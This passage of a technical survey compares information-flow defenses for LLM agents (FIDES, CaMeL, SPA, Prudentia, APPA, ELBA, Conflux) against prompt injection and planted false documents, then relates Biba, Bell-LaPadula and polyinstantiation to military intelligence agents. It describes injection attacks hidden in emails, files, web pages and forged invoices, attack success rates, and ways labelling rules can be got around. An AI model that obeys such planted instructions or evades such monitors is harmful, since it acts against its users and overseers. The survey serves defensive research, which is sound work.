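Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack. Its attacks are instructions planted in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o and no attacks, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. With labels and policy checks but no hidden text, it completed 42%. FIDES, which hides text in variables, completed 61% without the checks and 50% with them. Hiding text therefore let the agent complete some tasks that the checks had blocked, but it also caused failures because GPT-4o often confused the variables. With the checks on, FIDES's lead over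 the ordinary agent was 8 points with GPT-4o and 16 with the reasoning model o1.

Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still open untrusted variables and act on them. With the checks, none succeeded against either. Many of FIDES's task failures were intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the integrity rule forbids.

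### Fixing the plan before reading anything

FIDES's planner works one step at a time and may open a variable if it gets stuck, whereas CaMeL, a 2025 system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, fixes the whole program in advance. *SPA* describes a planning model that turns the user's request into code before any tool runs, and a quarantined model that interprets the results but cannot change the code. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about those records. These policies can be more specific than a lattice can express, but someone has to write every one correctly.

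CaMeL can summarize three emails and send the summary to a named person, because the steps are the same whatever the emails contain. It cannot read a to-do list and then choose tools based on the items. Costa and colleagues classified 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks, 10% of its travel tasks and about 43% of its banking and Slack tasks as depending on data in this way.

A fixed plan also helps prevent leaks through the order of tool calls, which FIDES does not prevent. If the planner chose the order before it read anything secret, the order reveals nothing unless the plan contains a branch. SPA also prevents leaks through branches. Its planner writes a complete plan in a small language with only six kinds of step, and a checker follows the labels through the plan before any of it runs. In the plan "if the report mentions a landing, check the weather at the port", the weather request takes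 on the report's label, although it contains no text from the report. The checker would reject the plan if the report were Secret and the weather service public.

SPA also keeps labels from one request to the next. Suppose that on Monday an agent retrieves an invoice in which an attacker has planted a false account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. SPA stores the invoice with its label. Tuesday's planner receives only a description of the invoice, which Monday's planner wrote before the invoice arrived, so nothing in the invoice can influence the new plan. When the plan retrieves the invoice and its label, the checker rejects the payment because the account number is untrusted, as it would for a legitimate invoice from the same source.

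The strict flow rules lowered SPA's task completion on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano from 53.0% to 29.0%. About 53% of runs ended when the checker rejected the plan, usually because untrusted data would have reached a tool that required trusted input. The planner gets no second attempt, since feedback from the checker could help an attacker find a plan that passes. The fixed plan had already defeated all but four of the 949 attacks, and the flow rules stopped those four.

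On a version of the benchmark that spreads each task over several requests, completion fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. But when an earlier request had saved what a later one needed, the later plan still retrieved it 89.9% of the time with the rules on, compared with 95.4% with them off.

### Planning around the rules

SPA's planner is not given the labels of stored results, and FIDES's planner is not given the policies, so either can trigger a block that it could have avoided. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia on top of FIDES to address this. Its planner is given the context label and each tool's policy, and must justify opening a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user for an endorsement, an authorised decision to treat untrusted data as trustworthy. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement lets the agent do all ten without the user approving each one.

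Kolluri and colleagues also object to how earlier studies measured how much flow rules hinder an agent. Those studies compared a protected agent that could not ask for help with an unprotected agent that could do anything. But products such as GitHub Copilot ask a person to approve most consequential actions, so a fairer measure is how many approvals each design needs. With the model o3-mini on AgentDojo, an ordinary agent that asked about every such action needed 48.2 approvals on average across all the tasks it completed. Labels alone cut this to 32.4, FIDES to 18.8, and Prudentia needed slightly fewer than FIDES. The share of tasks completed with no approval at all rose from 24.3% for the ordinary agent to 50.1% for FIDES and 59.1% for Prudentia.

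With o4-mini, the benefit over FIDES was larger. Prudentia completed 73.2% of tasks with 19.2 approvals, while FIDES completed 75.7% with 36.8. No people took part in these tests. The researchers counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed a user would grant it whenever the task succeeded.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, Prudentia stopped every attack and needed no approvals. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the users in WASP only want to upvote or comment on a post, so the planner never needs to read what strangers have written.

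Prudentia has no equivalent of endorsement for secrets. Kolluri and colleagues left it out because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation, so they prefer to ask about each call. In a multilevel system, the ten-to-one saving therefore applies to Biba's rules but not to Bell-LaPadula's.

### Recovering after a block

*APPA* focuses on what an agent can do after the monitor refuses a call. It proves that reading more data never helps, because each new item can only tighten the label. The monitor therefore searches for a permitted way to proceed and reports it to the agent. An authority, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another model, can approve that exact call once without changing the label. A registered program can produce a cleaned version of the data. Both the authority and the program are trusted subjects in Bell-LaPadula's terms.

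The agent can also avoid a block by doing a risky read in a child branch, a temporary copy of itself. The branch starts with the parent's label, since otherwise an agent could drop its label by starting a branch. It then reads an untrusted page and returns only values in a format fixed in advance, such as a ticket number or a severity rating. APPA deletes the branch's context, so the page's text never reaches the parent. The format limits how much information comes back, but does not make that information true or less secret. If a branch reads a Top Secret report and returns a number, the number is still Top Secret unless someone with authority has decided otherwise.

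APPA checks labels before a call as well as after it. One of its test tools reads a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A monitor that checked only the agent's current label would allow the call and detect the confidential data only after it had been sent. APPA instead works out what the label would be after the read and blocks the call if the recipient is not allowed to see the ledger.

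The researchers tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 office scenarios, agents with APPA completed 88% to 90% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. With the rules off, agents completed 90% to 92.5% of tasks, and 30% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. Luna's completion rate fell to 35% without the suggested remedies and to 56.5% without child branches. On AgentThreatBench, which other researchers built, agents with APPA completed 64% to 77% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded.

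These are the best results of any system, but they come mainly from a benchmark designed to test the features APPA adds. In the same tests, two configurations of FIDES completed 36% to 46% of Bench-Corp tasks and let about 30% of attacks through. That comparison is weak evidence against FIDES, because the policies APPA's developers wrote for FIDES left out several of the benchmark's rules, such as those about exact recipients.

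### Rejecting unsafe programs

ELBA, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control*, has the agent write its actions as Haskell programs. The type of a Haskell program determines which outside effects it may have, such as writing a file. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if it has effects the developer has not permitted. While the program runs, an existing Haskell library tracks labels and raises an error if a write would break the flow rules.

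An ELBA agent can start a helper whose label rises separately. The helper returns a sealed result, which the agent can pass on without reading. Unlike a quarantined model, the helper may use tools, as far as its current label allows. ELBA can therefore handle tasks where the next step depends on what the helper has read.

*Language-Based Agent Control* compares ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. With policies on and no attacks, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6. That is exactly twice as many for three of the models and 1.5 times as many for Opus 4.8, which fits the paper's summary of "roughly twice as many". But 21 tasks is a small sample, and one of the 95% confidence intervals for the difference runs from −7.4 to +34.1 percentage points. The runs under attack are firmer evidence because there were 105 per model for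 each type of attack. In those runs, ELBA completed between 1.5 and 2.3 times as many tasks as CaMeL. ELBA took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model more often.

In both systems, every model resisted all 105 standard attacks even with policies off. The researchers therefore simulated a worst case in which a helper that reads an attacker's text receives that text as its only instructions. Up to 42% of these injections succeeded without policies. With policies, none of 735 succeeded for any model, but the share of tasks completed fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

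### What enforcement costs

| System and source of figures | Benchmark and models | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on | Attacks that succeeded, rules on | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | AgentDojo; GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | None | None allowed |
| Prudentia, Kolluri and colleagues | AgentDojo; o4-mini | – | 73%, with approvals | None, by assumption | 19.2 in total |
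| CaMeL, *Language-Based Agent Control* | AgentDojo, Slack only; four models | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 | None | Not counted |
| ELBA, *Language-Based Agent Control* | AgentDojo, Slack only; four models | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 | None | Not counted |
| SPA, *SPA* | AgentDojo; GPT-5.4 nano | 53% | 29% | None | None allowed |
| APPA, *APPA* | Bench-Corp; three models | 90–92.5% | 88–90% | None | Not counted |

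Each AgentDojo row fairly compares the same system with and without the rules, and the systems completed between about a sixth and 70% fewer tasks with the rules on. The rows can't be used to rank the systems against each other, because the models, policies and tasks differ. CaMeL's figures also come from the developers of a rival system.

The attack column is weaker evidence than it looks. If the labels and policies are right, a deterministic check must stop every attack that breaks them, so zero successful attacks mainly shows that the programmers made no mistakes. Leading models also now resist AgentDojo's injections without help, which is why APPA's developers left the benchmark out. ELBA's worst-case test is better evidence because it does not depend on the model noticing the attack.

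Flow rules should interfere less with an agent's work as models improve, since better planners confuse variables less often and can plan around a block. Some interference will remain because it is built into the rules. If a policy forbids following instructions in an untrusted file, no planner can follow them without breaking the policy unless somebody endorses the file.

### Dropping the labels of unused inputs

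All these systems give a model's output the labels of everything the model read. A less conservative approach tries to identify which inputs affected the output and keeps only their labels. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the most careful version. Its tool examines the model's attention and is trained on annotated examples to distinguish inputs the model uses from those it merely reads.

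They prove that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only if the model attends to it. But a model attends to every input at least slightly, and they also prove that an input with very little attention can still decide the answer. Testing for influence by removing one document at a time fails when two documents contain the same secret, because removing either one leaves the output unchanged, so neither appears to have had any influence. Methods that measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in an input stop working when the model is almost certain of its answer.

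Sightline therefore offers a statistical guarantee. Users choose an error rate, such as 1%, and the tool sets its threshold so that it misses at most that share of true influences, averaged over the places where programs call a model. Xu and colleagues tested it on four open models, with calls from 2,103 groups of related software projects. At the 1% setting, it removed 44% to 66% of the unnecessary labels. In a test with an agent, it removed about half, and no attack got past the integrity policy.

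In the software projects, Sightline dropped roughly 5% to 9% of all labels, a smaller saving than these percentages suggest, because only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no influence on the output. Agents that retrieve many irrelevant documents may benefit more.

Noninterference is no longer guaranteed. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for finding bugs, but an agent makes many calls. If 100 calls each use one secret input and misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Misses probably cluster, which would lower that figure, but Sightline would then miss some kinds of document far more often than others.

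The 1% rate also holds only if new calls resemble those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write documents that make new calls differ. Xu and colleagues count an influence only if it is visible in the output. This includes decisions, such as which port to choose in the weather email, but not a message hidden in the choice of words. Sightline is therefore better suited to suggesting a level to a human reviewer than to setting the label that controls access.

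The method by Siddiqui and others is safer because it regenerates the answer without the excluded text, so a wrong guess about influence usually produces a worse answer instead of a wrong label.

### Dividing the work among agents

Builders can also slow label creep by giving sensitive and ordinary work to different agents. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with two labels, high and low, and no language model. When 4 of 20 tool calls introduced sensitive data, the share of calls labelled high was about five percentage points greater with a central coordinator than with direct links between the agents that needed to communicate, because the coordinator picks up every label that passes through it.

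Using more agents and giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them both helped. But more agents also mean more links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, and 20 have 190. No arrangement stopped the labels from spreading, so Gregory and colleagues concluded that such systems also need a way to downgrade information.

### What the tests leave out

Every result above depends on correct labels. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, which required knowing in advance where the attacks would appear. Real systems have to rely on rules of thumb. The labels that Microsoft developed with GitHub, the code-sharing site, mark files in private projects as private and trusted, and files in public projects as public and untrusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a private project, the agent will treat it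 as trusted.

Someone also has to describe the tools. To add an outside service to Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer must specify the format of each tool's results, write a function that computes their labels, and write or choose a policy. GitHub's command-line agent has policies for only some of its tools. APPA lets a tool start without a description and marks the labels of its results as unknown. The agent can work with those results until a check depends on a missing label. The monitor then blocks the call unless an approved procedure can supply the label.

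Answers to users also need checking, as APPA's tests show. One FIDES configuration did not check what passed from the agent's memory to the user. When the agents' instructions encouraged them to follow embedded commands, 103 of 150 attacks through the memory succeeded. SPA checks each item before displaying it and shows a marker in place of anything the user is not allowed to see.

These tests cover office tasks with very few labels, which is their largest gap for a multilevel system. Costa and colleagues hid text based only on its integrity, never its secrecy, and used just two integrity levels. Hiding text also doesn't lower the label of the finished work. If a quarantined model summarizes ten reports, each from a different compartment, the planner's context can stay Unclassified, but the summary is labeled with all ten compartments, and few people are allowed to read it.

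Some recent designs use labels that look more like military ones. *Agenra* (2026) gives each value a sensitivity level, a set of categories and a trust mark, which is close to a level with compartments plus a simple version of Biba. *enclawed* (2026) adopts Bell-LaPadula as the main model for an AI assistant's gateway and leaves Biba for future work. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) includes a preset US scale from Unclassified to Top Secret, with compartments and markings such as NOFORN, and uses it to decide which tool servers an agent may connect to.

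These designs use classification terms, but we know of no public test of an agent on documents with real classification labels. Such a test would need to record how often a planner has to open a classified document to choose its next step. Analysts do this constantly when they follow a lead from one report to the next, and each time an agent did the same, its context label would rise just as it would without variables.

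## Can an agent follow Biba if it must read open-source and captured material?

Strict Biba forbids a program from reading anything less trustworthy than itself, but most of what an intelligence agent has to read is less trustworthy. Web pages, intercepted messages and captured documents come from people the agent's owner has no reason to trust, and some of them want to mislead their readers. An agent limited to high-integrity sources could read its commander's orders and its own software manuals, but almost nothing about the enemy.

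### False orders and false facts

Untrustworthy text can harm an agent in two ways. In prompt injection, the text contains instructions that the agent follows. For example, a web page might include an instruction to forward files, and an agent that reads the page obeys. In deception, the text contains false claims. Suppose the enemy leaves behind a forged plan for a landing at the northern port. The plan contains no instructions for the agent, which summarizes it accurately. The commander reads the summary and sends troops to the wrong port.

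*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers prevent SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the user's text. Ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the newer defenses for agents put the check outside the model.

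The comparison also shows why deception is harder to deal with. A well-built database never runs a customer's address as a command, but it will still store a false address. Similarly, an agent that never obeyed a stranger's text could still repeat a forged plan. Narisetty and colleagues point out that checks on tool calls don't stop a poisoned document from producing a misleading summary, and that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this harm from their goals. FIDES has the same gap because its quarantined model can still give wrong yes-or-no answers.

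Biba's rules cover both threats because they depend on where information came from, not on whether it is a command or a claim. A program that has read the forged plan may not change a trusted file, regardless of how the plan affected the program. But the same restriction applies to a program that has read a genuine plan.

### What each policy lets the agent do

Suppose there are two integrity levels, high and low. An agent starts at high integrity, and its maximum security level is Secret. It maintains a target list, which is Secret and high-integrity, and can write low-integrity notes.

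| Material | Secrecy | Integrity | Strict integrity | Low-water mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captured plan | Secret | Low | The agent may not read it | The agent may read it, but may then write only notes | The agent may read it and still change the target list |
| Public web page | Unclassified | Low | The agent may not read it | The agent may read it, but may then write only notes | The agent may read it and still change the target list |
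| Commander's order | Secret | High | The agent may read it and change the target list | The agent may read it and change the target list | The agent may read it and change the target list |

Strict integrity allows a different agent, started at low integrity, to read all three documents and write notes, but that agent can never modify the target list. Under the low-water mark policy, one agent can do both jobs if it updates the list before it reads the captured plan.

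The ring policy is the worst choice here, though it looks the most convenient. It would let the agent copy coordinates from the forged plan straight into the target list, and a good forgery would pass most checks the agent could make.

The secrecy labels restrict the agent separately from the integrity labels. After reading only the web page, the agent may write an Unclassified press digest but not the target list. After reading only the commander's order, it may change the list but not write the digest. Under the low-water mark, it may do neither after reading the captured plan. A report that draws on all three documents is Secret and low-integrity, as is most of what an intelligence agent would write.

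A low integrity label is acceptable on an assessment, since its readers expect uncertainty. It becomes a problem when the assessment should lead to an action. Low-integrity agents can read the material and a separate high-integrity agent can act, but under Biba the high-integrity agent cannot read the others' notes until somebody endorses them.

### What broke in LOMAC and Windows Vista

*LOMAC* (Fraser, 2001) describes a trial of the low-water mark on ordinary computers, using a Linux add-on with two integrity levels. System programs and settings were high, while users' files and everything from the network were low. A running program dropped to low as soon as it read from the network or a low file, and any program it started afterwards was also low. An attacker who took over a web server therefore could not alter the system's files, even with an administrator's rights. The add-on could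 not detect whether a program had been compromised, so it demoted every program that might have been.

Some ordinary programs exist to do exactly what this rule forbids:

- One program fetches a computer's network settings from a remote server and writes them into a protected file.
- The system log collects messages from low-integrity programs in a high-integrity file.
- Administrators who log in from elsewhere send their commands over the network, so LOMAC would demote their sessions before they could change anything.

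Fraser handled these cases with a short list of trusted programs that LOMAC never demoted. If an attacker took over one of these programs while it ran at the high level, LOMAC would not prevent the damage. LOMAC also treated all temporary files as low, so text editors and compilers that depended on them could not run at high integrity.

Fraser wanted ordinary users to hardly notice LOMAC, and some evidence suggests he succeeded. When he reinstalled it on his chief scientist's workstation without telling him, the scientist, who used the machine only lightly, did not notice for 11 days. But LOMAC was unobtrusive partly because it left users' own files unprotected at the low level. An earlier version with three levels protected some of those files, but Fraser dropped that scheme because it forced people to run separate text editors for files at different levels and remember which one to use.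 An intelligence office would need the more intrusive kind, because its reports are users' files.

Demotion, like the high-water mark, can also stop a program halfway through a task, because a program that opens an untrusted file loses the right to write to the trusted file it already has open. *Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from the Secure Systems Lab at Stony Brook University, calls this self-revocation and notes that application writers do not plan for it. The lab's design instead blocks the program from opening the untrusted file, so the program fails earlier, when it can handle the error better.

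According to Microsoft's *What is the Windows Integrity Mechanism?*, a Windows Vista program keeps a fixed integrity level instead of being demoted when it reads lower-integrity data. It can read data at any level but cannot change anything at a higher level. Microsoft rejected the low-water mark because a demoted program might still hold open connections to trusted files. Closing those connections would disrupt the program, but leaving them open would let other low-integrity programs take over the demoted program and use its connections.

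Vista's rules amount to Biba's ring policy. Microsoft assumed that programs would either handle untrusted data at a low level or verify it first, but Windows did not enforce this. One result, described in Microsoft's *How the Integrity Mechanism Is Implemented in Windows Vista*, is that an administrator's high-integrity programs share user settings with her medium-integrity ones. Chaudhuri, Naldurg and Rajamani, in *A Type System for Data-Flow Integrity on Windows Vista*, observe that under these rules an attack on trusted data can succeed only if trusted code takes part. An untrusted program cannot write to the trusted file, so a trusted program has to carry the bad data there. They propose checking trusted programs for such flows in advance. Ordinary code can pass this check, but a language model would always fail it, since any text it reads may affect anything it writes.

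Vista's integrity levels also did little to protect secrecy. Microsoft's *Mandatory Integrity Control in Windows Vista* describes an email attachment that runs at low integrity and can read the user's data but not alter it. An agent demoted to low integrity likewise needs Bell-LaPadula's rules to stop it from leaking what it knows.

Agents should cope with demotion better than Linux programs did. The monitor checks each tool call separately, so an agent usually has no open connection to a trusted file that the monitor would need to close. When the monitor refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as text and can plan around it. The monitor could also use the Stony Brook idea and warn the agent, before it opens a web page, that it will lose permission to finish the task if it does. But the monitor would still need exceptions, as LOMAC did. An agent that updates a watch list from intercepted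 messages would need one for the same reason as the program that wrote network settings on a remote server's behalf.

### Agents that lose privileges as they read

Narisetty and colleagues use the low-water mark to explain a family of recent defenses. In their account, a demoted agent can regain its integrity only by endorsement through a trusted channel. They treat the system's standing instructions and the user's direct input as high-integrity and everything else as untrusted, including stored memories and the output of other agents.

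One member of this family, Progent, checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. In one test, the agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three of AgentDojo's four settings. Progent cut the average success rate of attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. An attack designed with knowledge of Progent did no better than the standard one, succeeding 2.6% of the time.

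The drop in task completion is clearest in the office workspace, where adding Progent cut it from 56.3% to 28.5% even though no attack had succeeded without Progent. These results are weaker evidence about Biba than the paper's framing suggests, because Progent does not track where the data in a tool call came from. The drop might also be smaller with a stronger model.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, a paper from November, stay closer to Biba. They replace the integrity level with a list of everyone whose text may have influenced the agent. An action with outside effects may go ahead only if everyone on the list has permission to take it under the organisation's existing access rules. If P(u) is the set of actions that person u may take, an agent influenced by u₁, …, uₙ may take only the actions in

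P(u₁) ∩ P(u₂) ∩ … ∩ P(uₙ)

Each new name can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so Buckley and Schroeder de Witt describe the rule as a form of Biba's low-water mark. In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer record with the status given in Ben's report. The update goes ahead only if both Ava and Ben are allowed to make it. Trust can therefore vary with the action. A supply officer's email could influence a fuel order but not the target list, whereas a single Biba level would give her the same trust for both.

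A captured document stops such an agent from acting at all. If nobody knows who wrote it, Conflux treats the whole context as unknown and refuses the action. If the record names an enemy officer as the author, the intersection is empty because he has no permissions. Listing the clerk who scanned the document as its author would get around the rule, but the guarantee requires a copy to keep its source's authors. The agent may still be able to report to its user, because Conflux governs messages by separate rules about who may see them. The guarantee does not cover those messages, so it does not protect the user from a false report.

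An agent can keep some of its privileges by choosing when to read. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt imagine two documents whose authors may each take a different one of two actions. Reading both documents first blocks both actions. They suggest reading the first document, acting on it, and then doing the same with the second. But by their own rule, the second action would fail because the first document's author is still on the list, so the agent would need a separate context for it. If one action depends on both documents, no plan works, which matters because much of an analyst's job is combining sources.

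Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that their rule prevents anyone from gaining privileges through the agent if the records of influence are complete. They have not shown how much useful work an agent could do under the rule, because the agent only read data in their AgentDojo runs. They also compared ways of recording authorship on 351 small abstract cases, without a language model. The rule blocked 35 of the 208 tasks that the agent could have completed safely when the record listed everyone who might have written a text, and none when the record was exact. Intelligence agencies' records will often be closer to the first kind.

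The records can also miss an influence that leaves no text. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt give the example of an attacker who controls a gateway, holds back some messages and passes others on unchanged. A government that blocks certain news sites could mislead an agent this way, even if every article that gets through is true and written by an honest author.

### Who may declare a captured document reliable?

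LOMAC included an early tool for endorsement, a program called lup. An administrator working at the high level could use it to copy a downloaded file into the protected part of the system, presumably after checking the file by hand. A software update is a fairly easy case because the administrator only has to decide whether it is safe to install.

Endorsing a captured plan could mean vouching that it came from the enemy's headquarters or that its contents are true. These are different claims, since a genuine plan may be out of date. NATO intelligence staffs grade them separately, with a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. F means nobody can judge the source's reliability, not that it ranks below E, so these grades do not fit Biba's ordered levels. Neither kind of endorsement should make the agent follow instructions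 in the plan.

Neither the agent that read the plan nor a second agent that reads it should endorse it, because the text may influence their decisions. A person has to endorse it, and should also check evidence outside the document, such as where soldiers found it and whether the units it mentions have moved. The best choice is whoever is responsible for the target list, because the team that captured the plan has an interest in its being important. That person should endorse only the specific claim needed for a specific use. For example, they can accept the port named in one paragraph for one entry on a watch list without trusting the other paragraphs.

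### Can agreement between sources raise integrity?

Under Biba's low-water mark, a summary of ten low-integrity reports is low-integrity even if they all agree. Analysts, however, rightly trust a claim more when independent sources agree on it. Suppose an enemy landing is as likely as not, and each source reports one 80% of the time when the enemy plans it and 20% of the time when it does not. Each independent report of a landing then multiplies the odds by 80/20 = 4, so three reports raise them to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

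That calculation fails if the sources are not independent. If two of the reports copy the third, the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80%. If the enemy controls all three sources and would send the same reports either way, the odds stay even. An agent with only the reports may be unable to tell these cases apart. Conflux's list of names would help it notice that several reports share an author, but not that two authors work for the same intelligence service.

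A person deciding whether to endorse a claim can use corroboration as evidence, but corroboration should not raise the claim's integrity label automatically. If ten agreeing web pages were enough to raise it, an enemy could simply publish ten pages. Agreement can support a factual claim, but it cannot give an instruction the authority of a commander's order, even if ten pages tell the agent to forward its files.

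### Certified procedures instead of levels

David Clark and David Wilson proposed a different integrity model, based on business accounting, in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Security Policies* (1987). They distinguish constrained data items, which must stay correct, from unconstrained ones, such as what a customer types into a form. Only certified transformation procedures may change constrained items, and each user may run only particular procedures on particular items. For example, a bank's transfer procedure takes the amount a customer typed, rejects it if it is invalid, and otherwise debits one account and credits another by the same sum. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it.

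In Biba, whether a program may change a file depends on the integrity levels of both, while in Clark and Wilson's model it depends on which procedure makes the change and who runs it. Their model therefore treats turning unreliable input into reliable data as a normal step with its own rules, whereas Biba requires a trusted subject to make an exception. Vista did not implement Clark and Wilson's model, but Microsoft recommends its concepts to designers whose programs take in untrusted data.

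A language model makes a poor certified procedure because nobody can state exactly what it does with its input. Its output should therefore count as unconstrained data. The agent could propose a change to the target list, and a small ordinary program could make the change only if the coordinates appear in two reports of different origin and two named officers have approved the coordinates.

*Language-Based Agent Control* contains a working example of this division. An agent compiles a bibliography and may search and sort papers as it likes, but the function that writes to the file accepts only entries that another approved function fetched from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. This prevents the agent from inventing a paper, but it can still pick the wrong one, because the approved function guarantees only where an entry came from. Similarly, software can check a captured plan's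 origins and signatures, but a person has to judge whether the enemy meant it to be found.

That person may have very little time. In June, Tucker (2026) described a targeting tool in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*. Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Frequent requests for endorsement would also cause approval fatigue. *Multilevel Security* raises this worry about Vista, where users had to upgrade downloaded files so often that they might learn to upgrade viruses on request. Officers could check more carefully if they endorsed only the few facts on which an action depends, such as a location and a time, and left the rest of the agent's report at low integrity.

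## What should a highly cleared agent tell a less cleared user?

Database designers faced this question long before there were agents. Suppose a navy keeps its ships in one table, and a Secret row records that Ship 7 is carrying missiles to Iran. A clerk working at Unclassified can't see that row, so she thinks the ship is free and tries to enter a cargo of engine spares for Cyprus. If the database refuses, she learns that it is hiding something about Ship 7. If it overwrites the hidden row, an Unclassified user has destroyed Secret data without knowing it. If it accepts her row and keeps the old one, it holds two contradictory records of one ship:

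| Ship | Cargo | Destination | Level of the row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship 7 | Missiles | Iran | Secret |
| Ship 7 | Engine spares | Cyprus | Unclassified |

The cargoes come from an example in *Multilevel Security*. Keeping both rows is called polyinstantiation, which means that several records with the same name exist at once, distinguished only by their levels. According to Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, the word comes from SeaView, a 1980s project to design a database that would meet class A1 of the Orange Book.

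An officer working at Secret can cause the same conflict. If the clerk's row already exists and the officer changes its destination to Iran, he writes Secret information down to the clerk's level. If the database instead raises the row to Secret, the clerk can still learn something from its disappearance.

Sandhu and Jajodia, in *Polyinstantiation for Cover Stories*, argue that once the clerk has tried to enter her row, some loss of secrecy, integrity or service is unavoidable. Refusing the row weakens secrecy, and keeping two rows weakens integrity. Forbidding all new Unclassified entries from the moment anyone enters a Secret one denies service. To avoid all three losses, a designer has to act earlier, for example by keeping Secret ships in a separate table.

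### When a database holds several versions of the truth

SeaView produced more contradictions because it classified each field separately and its rules generated combinations of the fields. In an example from Blaustein and colleagues, an Unclassified row says that the starship Enterprise is exploring Talos, and a Secret user enters that it is really spying on Rigel. SeaView also stored two missions that nobody had entered, exploring Rigel and spying on Talos. If users entered one mission at each of four levels, the four objectives and four destinations combined into 16 rows. Sandhu and Jajodia's design allows at most one row per level for each ship, and adds a second version only when a cleared user explicitly asks for a cover story, a false but plausible record for less cleared readers.

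Ordinary mistakes can cause confusion even with one row per level. Blaustein and colleagues imagine an operator who learns that the Enterprise has a Secret spying mission but enters it at Top Secret by mistake. A second operator enters the new destination, Rigel, at Secret. An Unclassified user registers a new supply ship as the Defiant, unaware that a secret warship already has that name. The table then has five rows for three ships, and none records that the Enterprise is going to spy on Rigel. If an enemy attacks Talos, even an officer with every clearance can't tell from the table which ships are nearby.

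The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command, successor to the Military Airlift Command, used a simpler scheme for its Global Decision Support System. Each item had at most one Unclassified and one Secret row, and Secret users saw a merged version in which the Secret values took precedence. But if the database combined two tables and only one had a Secret row for an item, that row was left out of the result, and a Secret user would have received the Unclassified destination. The developers avoided this by combining the tables in their own software.

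Some critics thought polyinstantiation was the wrong tool even for deliberate deception. Blaustein and colleagues cite Simon Wiseman's argument that cover stories don't need it, and that it is a poor way to create them because spurious ones are hard to prevent. Cuppens and Gabillon (2001), in *Cover Story Management*, call the technique ambiguous and propose another. In the table for Ship 7, for example, a reader can't tell whether the Cyprus row is a deliberate lie, an honest mistake or an old plan.

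### A false answer, a blank or "classified"

In *Restricted Polyinstantiation* (1990), Sandhu and Jajodia rejected the charge that multilevel databases have to give less cleared users false answers, and they developed their alternative further in *Honest Databases That Can Keep Secrets* (1991). In their scheme, before recording a Secret destination, the officer logs in at Unclassified and marks the field "restricted". He then logs in at Secret and enters "Iran". The clerk can see the mark, and the database rejects her attempts to change the field.

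Marking the field "restricted" would work better than leaving it blank, because the clerk could fill in a blank field and bring back the original conflict. Only a few people have the privilege to remove the mark.

The mark tells the clerk that a secret exists, but a person decided to reveal that much, and a Trojan horse running at Secret cannot set the mark to send signals. The privilege of setting the mark also needs careful control because, as Sandhu and Jajodia point out, someone who wrongly marked every flight's destination as restricted could ground a whole fleet.

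| Answer to "Where is Ship 7 going?" | What the clerk learns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Cyprus" | Nothing, if the story fits everything else she knows | She plans around a false destination |
| A blank | Possibly nothing | She fills in the blank, or assumes the ship is free |
| "Classified" | That the ship has a secret destination | She, or a spy, becomes curious |

*Multilevel Security* associates the first answer with the United States and the third with Britain. In American practice, the officer enters a Low cover story together with the real cargo. A British system returns "classified" to anyone who tries to see or change a record above their level. The British method is simpler to engineer and avoids some mistakes, such as a clerk adding a container of ammunition for Cyprus to a ship bound for Iran, but everyone tends to need the highest clearance to do their work. However,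 Britain still uses cover stories when the word "classified" would draw attention to a covert mission.

SWORD, a database project at Britain's Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, followed the British approach and put a marker in place of any value the user could not see. Sandhu and Jajodia objected that a single Secret ship name would permanently stop anyone from adding ships to the table. According to Blaustein and colleagues, this serious fault arises only if the designer allows ship names to have a higher level than the table.

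Answering "classified" is a better default than giving a false destination. That answer reveals a limited fact that somebody chose to reveal, while the harm from a false destination depends on what people later do with it.

### A session that does not know the secret

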